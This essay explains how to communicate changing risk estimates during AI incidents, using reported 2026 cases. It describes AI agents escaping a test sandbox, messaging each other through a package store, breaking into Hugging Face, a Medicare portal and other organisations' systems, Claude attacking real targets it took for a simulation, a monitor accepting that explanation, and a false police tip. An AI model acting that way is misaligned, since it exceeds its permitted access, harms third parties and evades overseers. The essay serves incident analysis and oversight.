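# Communicating fast-changing risk estimates during an AI incident

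## What a risk estimate says, and how reporting it can go wrong

Risk communication in an emergency means telling people how likely harm is, and what they can do about it, while the facts are still coming in. Weather services, seismologists and public health agencies have practised it for decades. AI developers, the outside groups that monitor them and the governments that oversee them now face the same task whenever an AI system does something harmful or unexpected.

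A typical case begins when monitoring software flags that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, has reached a server it had no permission to use. Nobody knows yet whether the agent copied anything, whether it went on to other machines, or whether the monitor is at fault. The engineer on call must decide whether to stop the test, and someone must soon tell other people how worried to be. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff faced the decision about stopping a test on June 27, 2026 and let it continue, weeks before the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

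Such events have no settled name. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm. Under its definitions, a near miss is an "AI hazard" (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes both. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, illustrate its limits with two examples. An event belongs in the archive if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes near misses, but notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

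The wider usage fits the early hours of an emergency better because nobody can yet tell a near miss from a harm. An AI incident is therefore an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. It is a developing incident while its cause, extent or consequences remain unknown.

### What the percentage has to state

A risk estimate is the probability that a stated harm happens within a stated time, given stated assumptions about the response. "A 10% risk" can't be interpreted without these details. It could refer to a routine security matter, such as the chance that the agent read one password, or to an emergency, such as the chance that it will use the password to shut down a hospital network. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of both probability and severity, so a possible explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk where many people live nearby.

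The time window matters just as much. A 10% daily risk, if it stays constant, comes to 52% over a week. The risk also depends on the response. The chance of harm might be 10% if the test continues and 1% if engineers cut the agent's network access. If an estimate doesn't state which response it assumes, readers may act on it and the estimate will then look wrong when the harm doesn't happen.

People who are given a bare percentage decide for themselves what it refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading. Most people in the four European cities did not, and they named it the least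 appropriate answer more often than either alternative. Their most common choice was that it would rain for 30% of the time. The confusion had only a small effect on what people said they would do. On average, those who understood the forecast would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, and those who thought it meant rain over 30% of the area would take one at 51%.

Less familiar risks are easier to misunderstand. Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many of them thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When he instead said that three to five of every 10 patients he treated had such problems, his patients seemed more at ease. Similarly, a customer told of "a 9% chance of data theft" could think that 9% of the data has been stolen.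 "Of 100 alerts like this one, about nine turn out to involve theft" is harder to misread.

### How new evidence changes the estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for revising an estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 100 alerts of a certain kind is serious. Investigators then find that the agent deleted some of its own activity logs, which they judge ten times as likely in a serious case as in a harmless one.

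Picture 10,000 such alerts, of which 100 are serious and 9,900 harmless. If agents delete logs in half of the serious cases and in 5% of the harmless ones, investigators will find deleted logs 50 times among the serious alerts and 495 times among the harmless. Of those 545 alerts, 50 are serious, or about 9%. The same calculation is shorter with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if serious ÷ probability of the evidence if harmless)

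The old odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or 9.2%. This is lower than many people expect, because harmless alerts are so numerous that even an oddity rare among them appears in more harmless alerts than serious ones.

A second clue of the same strength would raise the estimate to 50%. If an engineer then found an innocent explanation for that clue, the estimate would fall back to 9%. Sound reasoning at every step can therefore produce published estimates of 1%, 9%, 50% and 9%, even though the sequence looks erratic to outsiders. The multiplication assumes that each clue is independent of the others. Two alarms triggered by the same log entry are one piece of evidence, but a hurried team can easily count them twice.

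The weakest part of the calculation is usually the starting figure. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that incident databases cannot provide this figure by themselves, because the number of reports also depends on how many systems are in use and how readily people report trouble. They were able to check one database against official records for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision. Between 2019 and early 2025, the monthly count in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the official count, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most kinds of AI incident have no official count for comparison.

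In the invented case, the deleted logs would imply a 1% risk if the starting rate were 1 in 1,000, and a 34% risk if it were 1 in 20. An analyst who thought both rates plausible could report 9% with a range of 1% to 34%. A range gives lower and upper values for an estimate to show how uncertain it is, and readers need to know what those values represent. Here, they are the results under the lowest and highest starting rates that the analyst takes seriously. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) finds some consensus among risk researchers that a probability should come with a judgment of how strong the knowledge behind it is, though the best way to communicate risk remains an open question.

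### When a small probability justifies action

Whether 9% is a lot depends on what it would cost to act. The action threshold is the probability above which a given protective step is worth its cost. Meteorologists derive it from what they call the cost-loss model. Let the step cost C, and let it avert a loss of L if the harm was on its way. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the harm, so acting is cheaper whenever

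p > C / L

If stopping the test means a loss of 1 and the harm would mean a loss of 50, the threshold for stopping is a 2% risk. Before anyone found the deleted logs, the risk was 1% and the expected loss 0.5, so it made sense to let the test run. At about 9%, the expected loss is about 4.6 and the engineer should stop the test, although the alert is still probably harmless. If stopping would avert only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4%, and the engineer should still stop the test.

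Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering a cry costs $60. Losing three sheep worth $200 each costs $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and as many as nine in ten of his cries could then be false alarms. By this reasoning, the fault lay with the villagers, who stopped listening after two or three.

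Most public warning systems have more than two alert levels, a few named grades of concern that are each tied to what people should do. The UK's Met Office grades severe weather green, yellow, amber or red, with advice to emergency services that ranges from "no severe weather" to "take action". Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, in *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, extend the cost-loss idea to such a scale. The forecaster writes down the loss for every pairing of warning level and actual weather, then issues the level with the lowest expected loss. They criticize the Met Office's rule because it doesn't specify any losses, so outsiders can't judge whether it strikes a sensible balance. They also stress that issuing no warning is itself a decision. Similarly, an engineer who waits for better evidence is deciding to run the test in the meantime.

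Economou and colleagues concede that estimating the losses is the hardest part, and teams have little experience of AI incidents to draw on. But the rule needs only the ratio of the losses. A team that cannot estimate the harm from a break-in at another company may still agree that it would be at least 50 times as bad as losing a day of testing, which is enough to justify stopping when the probability of a break-in reaches 2%.

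### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the harm it warned of. A miss is a harm that happens without a warning. The invented alerts show how the choice of threshold trades one for the other, if each decision to stop a test counts as a warning and stopping always averts the harm:

| Rule for 10,000 alerts | Tests stopped | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
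|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at every alert | 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Stop only if the agent deleted logs | 545 | 495 | 50 | 3,045 |
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. The middle rule has the lowest overall loss, even though 91% of its stops are false alarms. If the loss from the harm were 500 instead of 50, stopping at every alert would have the lowest overall loss, and 99% of the stops would be false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence.

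When most warnings come to nothing, the number of false alarms is poor evidence of a forecaster's skill. A better test is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. Events given a 20% chance, for example, should happen about 20% of the time. Judging calibration takes a long record, because a single 9% estimate is compatible with both a quiet week and a disaster. Serious AI incidents may be too few to give any one developer such a record. Good calibration is not enough either, since an analyst who gave every one of the 10,000 alerts a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which tests to stop. Some apparent false alarms are successes, because a warning that works prevents the harm that would have proved it right.

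The cost-loss rule assumes that people go on responding. Alarm fatigue is a weaker response to warnings after many that seemed unnecessary. Roulston and Smith add it to the model by supposing that the share of people who comply rises with the threshold, so that a forecaster who warns only at 30% or above gets 30% compliance. Suppose also that every forecast probability is equally common and that acting costs almost nothing. The average cost, as a share of the possible loss, is then

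½ − w(1 − w²)/2

where w is the warning threshold. It is lowest when w is 1/√3, or about 58%. With full compliance, the best threshold would have been close to zero.

That is a large shift, and it depends on an assumed link between threshold and compliance that Roulston and Smith themselves call poorly understood. When they assumed that high-probability forecasts were rare and the public was very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%. Finding out how strongly real people react to false alarms requires field evidence, such as the research on tornado warnings. Economou and colleagues cite an argument that false alarms damage trust little when people understand the reason for them, which would favour explaining warnings over issuing fewer.

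A high threshold is also dangerous, because people may take silence for safety. False reassurance is a statement that leads people to believe a risk is lower than the evidence supports. Italian officials were accused of it over comments they made before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Even an accurate statement can be falsely reassuring. On the first morning, when nobody has yet read the logs, "We have no evidence that the agent took customer data" is accurate, but most readers will take it as good news.

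Organisations can build either error into their rules. An escalation trigger is a condition set in advance that obliges staff to pass an incident up the organisation or outside it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria to ten AI incidents and compared the results with existing law. Under California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. In effect, this sets the threshold at certainty, and the developer is badly placed to see damage on someone else's machines. Other criteria can be met permanently by a low-level harm spread across millions of users, and staff learn nothing from a trigger that is always on. Gomez and colleagues would escalate such harms when their rate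 or severity changes abnormally.

### Who has to decide what

The same estimate goes to people who face very different choices. Responders, mainly the developer's technical, security and legal staff, decide whether to stop a test, cut off access or call in help. These steps are often minor and reversible, so responders have a low threshold for acting. They need the raw evidence as well as the estimate.

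Affected organisations, such as a company whose servers the agent entered, have to weigh their own costs. Suppose the loss to such a company would again be 50. Replacing its passwords costs 1, which gives a threshold of 2%, and taking its main service offline costs 10, which gives a threshold of 20%. At a probability of 9%, it should replace the passwords and keep the service running. It can work this out only if the developer reports the probability and the harm it refers to, rather than just saying "we are monitoring the situation".

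Regulators decide whether to investigate, warn other companies or order a halt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, separates regulators' needs from those of responders in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It describes response as real-time work to contain the damage, and reporting as a formal, usually one-way notice that lets an authority oversee the industry. The Forum warns that broad definitions of a reportable incident would bury the serious reports, and that deadlines that assume a finished analysis would produce unreliable ones. Its members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules and long deadlines. The objection to deadlines is also much weaker if an early report can give a probability and a range instead of a cause.

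Members of the public have the fewest options. They can change a password, stop using a product for a while, ignore a suspicious message, or do nothing. They need to know which of these applies to them and when to expect the next bulletin (a dated statement in a series about the incident).

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for separate playbooks for providers, deployers and regulators. These groups can share a single estimate and still need separate advice, since people who stand to lose different amounts should act at different probabilities. The harder problem is who sets the threshold for issuing any warning. In the first days that is usually the developer, which loses reputation and business from a false alarm, while much of the harm from failing to report a real risk falls on others. A developer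 that counted only its own losses would wait for a higher probability than the affected companies would want.

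## What OpenAI and Anthropic said as their models' break-ins came to light

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both published statements while still investigating, and both later had to correct or qualify them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were looking for something that would help them pass ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents had escaped from the sandbox where OpenAI runs the exercises, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. OpenAI leaves out some of the safeguards in its public products during these exercises so that the results reflect a model's full ability.

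### The warnings inside OpenAI

The dates of the early warnings come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, which appeared on August 26, more than six weeks after the break-in ended.

Around May 26, an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission and had been exchanging messages with other agents through a shared store of software packages. The agents were supposed to work separately. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

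The agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before that alert. Responders discovered this only on July 5, after heavy use by the agents crashed the store and set off another alert. This time, the responders took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software.

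Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had regained internet access by a different route and set up a new message board. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

According to OpenAI, the leaders running incident response in early July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. But the team in May and the responders on June 27 had both seen it. Each observation had a fairly innocent explanation, since models often scan networks during hacking tests and servers often crash. Together, the observations suggested that agents kept looking for a way out and told each other what they had found. Anyone who knew all of this on July 7 would have had reason to expect another attempt after the restart, even with the known flaw repaired.

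OpenAI did not notice the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs in response to an alert about unusual use of credentials. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, so the companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same event.

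OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that these signals "should have" done so.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff are expected to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In effect, this sets a very low threshold for action and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI also reports that its current monitors, which read models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped in July, but the 30-minute rule better addresses the mistake of June 27, when staff had an alert and let the run continue.

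### What the public heard, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the break-in ended, distinguished what the company knew from what remained uncertain. The company had established that an AI agent got into some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. It was still assessing whether the agent had reached customers' or partners' data, and it did not know which model was responsible. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, and it had checked its published software and found it clean. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

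On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It called its findings preliminary and said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release, though many readers would have taken "pre-release" to mean a forthcoming product.

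Two other passages in the July 21 post could also mislead readers. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That accurately describes the July 19 alert, but the post gave no dates, so readers could think OpenAI had detected the break-in while it was happening. The alert came six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. The post also described the test environment as "highly isolated", although an OpenAI team had seen an agent get onto the internet in May. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the post knew about that.

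The July 28 update added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It also named the software whose flaw had let them out. The next day OpenAI named the security company CrowdStrike, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and the AI safety group Redwood Research as its outside advisers.

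Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, describes a report that the agents had also entered the systems of Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face then "quietly" edited its account to clarify that Modal's infrastructure was intact and that the agents had exploited a program one of Modal's customers was running there. The correction mattered to every other Modal customer, but an unannounced edit was a poor way to deliver it because people who had read the first version had no reason to look again.

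In early August, OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the talk covered the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The August 26 documents then set out the full sequence of alerts and decisions. In the accompanying post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that developers could lose control of current models.

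By then the company had paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that both companies had paused some training and slowed some releases, though neither was stopping. Such decisions are expensive, so outsiders can learn something about risk from them. A pause suggests that a company thinks the risk has passed its own threshold, but outsiders can't tell where that threshold is or how far the risk exceeds it.

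Neither Hugging Face's statement of July 16 nor any of OpenAI's posts between July 21 and August 26 gave a probability of further harm. OpenAI came closest in July, when it wrote that it expected such incidents to become "more commonplace" but gave no rate or date, and again in August. In the August post, it reported that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so this could mean a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%, which would justify very different precautions.

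### What "no evidence found" means

OpenAI said in its July 28 update that its review so far had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face break-in. How reassuring this is depends on how much OpenAI had reviewed by then and how likely the review was to find such activity.

The comparison also excluded break-ins to single accounts, because OpenAI described the Hugging Face case as the compromise of a whole platform. The same update mentioned several such break-ins. The sentence was also unclear about how OpenAI rated the damage to itself. Agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on July 19, and the company included that in its later account of the incident. A reader in July could not have known whether "other activity" covered it.

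Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much reassurance an empty search can offer. Suppose that a fraction p of all test runs involve a break-in. The chance that n independent runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

if (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, then p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 runs contain no break-ins, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate, 300 runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time. After 100,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 per 100,000, and no number of clean runs brings it to zero.

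The rule assumes that the search would have noticed every case. If it would have noticed only a share d of them, the bound becomes

3 / (n × d)

The bound therefore doubles if the search catches half of all break-ins, and rises tenfold if it catches a tenth. A search that could not have caught any break-ins provides no bound, however many runs it covered.

The runs must also be independent, but OpenAI's agents shared what they learned. Once one agent found a way out, others could use it, so an investigator learns much less from 1,000 runs connected by a message board than from 1,000 separate ones. Finally, the bound describes the models and tests that were searched, so it applies to the next model only if that model behaves in much the same way.

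OpenAI gave neither n nor d on July 28. Its sentence may have been completely accurate, but nobody outside the company could turn it into an estimate. "We have checked 40,000 of about 200,000 runs with a method that finds roughly four in five known cases" would have been just as preliminary. It would also have let readers calculate a bound of about 9 per 100,000. (These figures are invented.)

### Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs

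OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reported three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The earliest incident dated from April.

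All three incidents happened in test environments from Irregular, an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials from a company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

Anthropic began the review on July 23, halted all cybersecurity tests the same day and identified the three incidents by July 24. It notified the affected organisations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

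Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000. With so few cases, the count could have been unusually low by chance. The rule of three applies when there are no incidents. For three incidents, its 3 is replaced by 7.75, which gives an upper bound of 5.5 per 100,000. A more cautious convention, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%, uses 8.77 and gives 6.2. By either bound, the true rate could plausibly be more than 2.5 times the observed one.

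Both figures rise if the search missed cases:

| Share of incidents the search would notice | Estimated rate per 100,000 runs | Upper bound per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| 20% | 10.6 | 31.1 |

The rate also depends on whether you count incidents or runs. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same company. For estimating how often a run goes wrong, six is the starting count, which gives 4.3 per 100,000 runs. But those four runs shared a scenario and a target, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

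Anthropic gave no probability of further harm in the July 30 post either, although it could have calculated one from its figures. If it had done another 10,000 runs under the same conditions, the chance of at least one more incident would have been about 19% at the observed rate and 46% at the upper bound. Since it had stopped the tests, the actual risk from them was much lower. A developer could publish its estimates of the risk with and without its response, so that the public could see how much the response had reduced it.

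### The fourth incident

US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter of September 2 that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about whether the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, in a longer assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January. The company had used AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts for its July search, and the agents had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

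So the company was wrong in July about which runs to search. The adjustment for imperfect detection does not cover this kind of error unless the analyst also allows for cases outside the search. The exact figure of 141,006 may have made the search seem more complete than it was.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

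Dividing four by 481 million gives a rate of less than 0.001 per 100,000, about 2,500 times lower than the July figure, even though Anthropic now knew of one more incident. The rate fell because the new total included training exercises, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents, where a break-in was presumably much less likely, and not because the models had become safer. Someone deciding whether to restart cybersecurity tests needs the rate in those tests.

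The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly encouraging. But a search that detects only 47% of cases would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic designed this one already knowing what the four looked like. Anthropic also reported that a separate set of monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried it most, because the monitor accepted the model's explanation that everything was happening in a simulation. If serious cases often come with the most persuasive explanations, an average detection rate will overstate the chance of catching those cases.

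The September assessment also withdrew much of Anthropic's July explanation. In July, the company had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training of models to behave as intended. Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company took "cautious optimism" from several facts, including that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

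After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were not, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers re-ran the newest model from points in the original transcript, it continued the attack more often than not, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and said its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly.

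Urgency justified publishing the count on July 30, but not a comforting explanation. The affected organisations needed to know what had happened to their systems and could do little with a theory about the model's beliefs. The explanation gave false reassurance, even though Anthropic had warned that three incidents were too few for firm conclusions.

The September assessment reported that in a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they are not estimates of real-world risk, because the researchers had designed the scenario to reproduce the failure. Anthropic considered the behaviour "unlikely" in ordinary use but gave no probability.

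### Demands for detail and reasons to withhold it

Three days after OpenAI's first statement, critics were asking for much more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had been aware of the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, posted a list of 13 points to investigate.

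OpenAI answered that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report when it finished, but did not set a date. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that the company was still trying to understand everything that happened.

On July 29, as Forlini pointed out, the public still did not know when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible. An unfinished investigation is a good reason not to announce a cause, but a weaker reason to withhold dates, because OpenAI could have said when it found out without settling why the agents behaved as they did.

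Other reasons for withholding information are stronger. In its first statement, OpenAI did not name the flawed software because the vendor was still fixing it and other attackers could have used the information. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had entered, but this also prevented outsiders from checking its conclusions. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents.

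Independent investigators can examine material that a company won't publish, within limits that the company usually sets. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, a METR contractor, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and, to protect its intellectual property, limited them to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also disclosed that it had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders.

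The bigger limitation was the scope. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and METR concentrated on July 7 onward. This scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The account of who saw the warnings in May and June and why nobody acted on them therefore rests largely on OpenAI's word. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader in some respects, as it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks.

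### The false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic published a further report on unintended actions by its models. One of these actions took place on July 18, before the company began any of its searches. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

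The police site's filter treated the tip as spam and no detective received it, according to Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic informed the police on October 7, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. That was 81 days after the event. The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

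The disclosure does not contradict Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity, because a stray web form is far less serious than a break-in. But that statement did not rule out less serious cases, just as OpenAI's wording in July had not ruled out smaller intrusions. False tips matter to people who run a tip line, but they will rank near the bottom of a severity scale built around hacking.

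Anthropic had improved its monitoring during those 81 days, but with a gap that it had already acknowledged. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, the company wrote that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a developer reviews one transcript in ten, it has a 10% chance of even looking at the record of a one-off mistake like the police tip. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not shorten the delay before discovery.

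## The Australian Medicare portal and the deadlines for telling governments

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on November 23 show the delays at OpenAI and inside the government.

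### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. Early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), it moved on to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs the site, did not notice.

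OpenAI found the break-in while looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs, and had logged it by August 12. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia's public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email the following afternoon. By September 15, they had confirmed the flaw, and they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian.

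The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. On September 22, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later.

| Step | Australian dates | Delay | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI logs the break-in | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, with better monitoring; Services Australia, by spotting the intruder |
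| OpenAI emails Services Australia | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Services Australia reads the email | September 10 to 11 | 35.5 hours | OpenAI, which chose the inbox; Services Australia |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | September 11 to 15 | 4 days | Services Australia |
| The prime minister's office hears | September 15 to 19 | 4 days | Services Australia and the Signals Directorate |
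| Services Australia contacts OpenAI | September 19 to 22 | 3 days | Services Australia |
| Albanese tells the public | September 22 to 24 | 2 days | The government |

By calendar date, this comes to 97 days, 83 before OpenAI's email and 14 after it. (Bot Mutiny counts 84 days before the email, but it uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email.) More than half of that time passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that part.

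### Why OpenAI waited

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to the affected parties, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He added that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI had also conceded, in an apology published a week earlier, that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

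The email OpenAI eventually sent had five paragraphs. It named the affected page and explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of some program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model took personal information or credentials, or that it kept access to the server.

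Services Australia could have acted on much less than this. It needed to know which page was affected and roughly how the agent had got in, and OpenAI must have known at least which page it was when it logged the incident. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Taking a statistics website offline for a few days does little harm, so even a small chance of a second intruder would have justified a warning in August.

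In July, OpenAI had warned JFrog within a day, and Anthropic had notified the organisations its models broke into within about three days. OpenAI did have far more to sort through, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Early notices to all of them would have included some false alarms, but a false alarm sent privately to a security team does little harm, because the team can check its own server. Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw about a day after they began testing it.

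The choice of inbox added to the delay and caused much of the anger. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Albanese calling the way OpenAI notified the government "unacceptable". OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

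Two more statements from the same hearing are hard to interpret. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, "but if we find more we will obviously adjust our approach". Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". Kwon at least made clear that his answer could change, but OpenAI was still working through about 50 petabytes of records, and he did not say what share it had covered. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, up from the four systems in earlier accounts.

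### Delays inside the government

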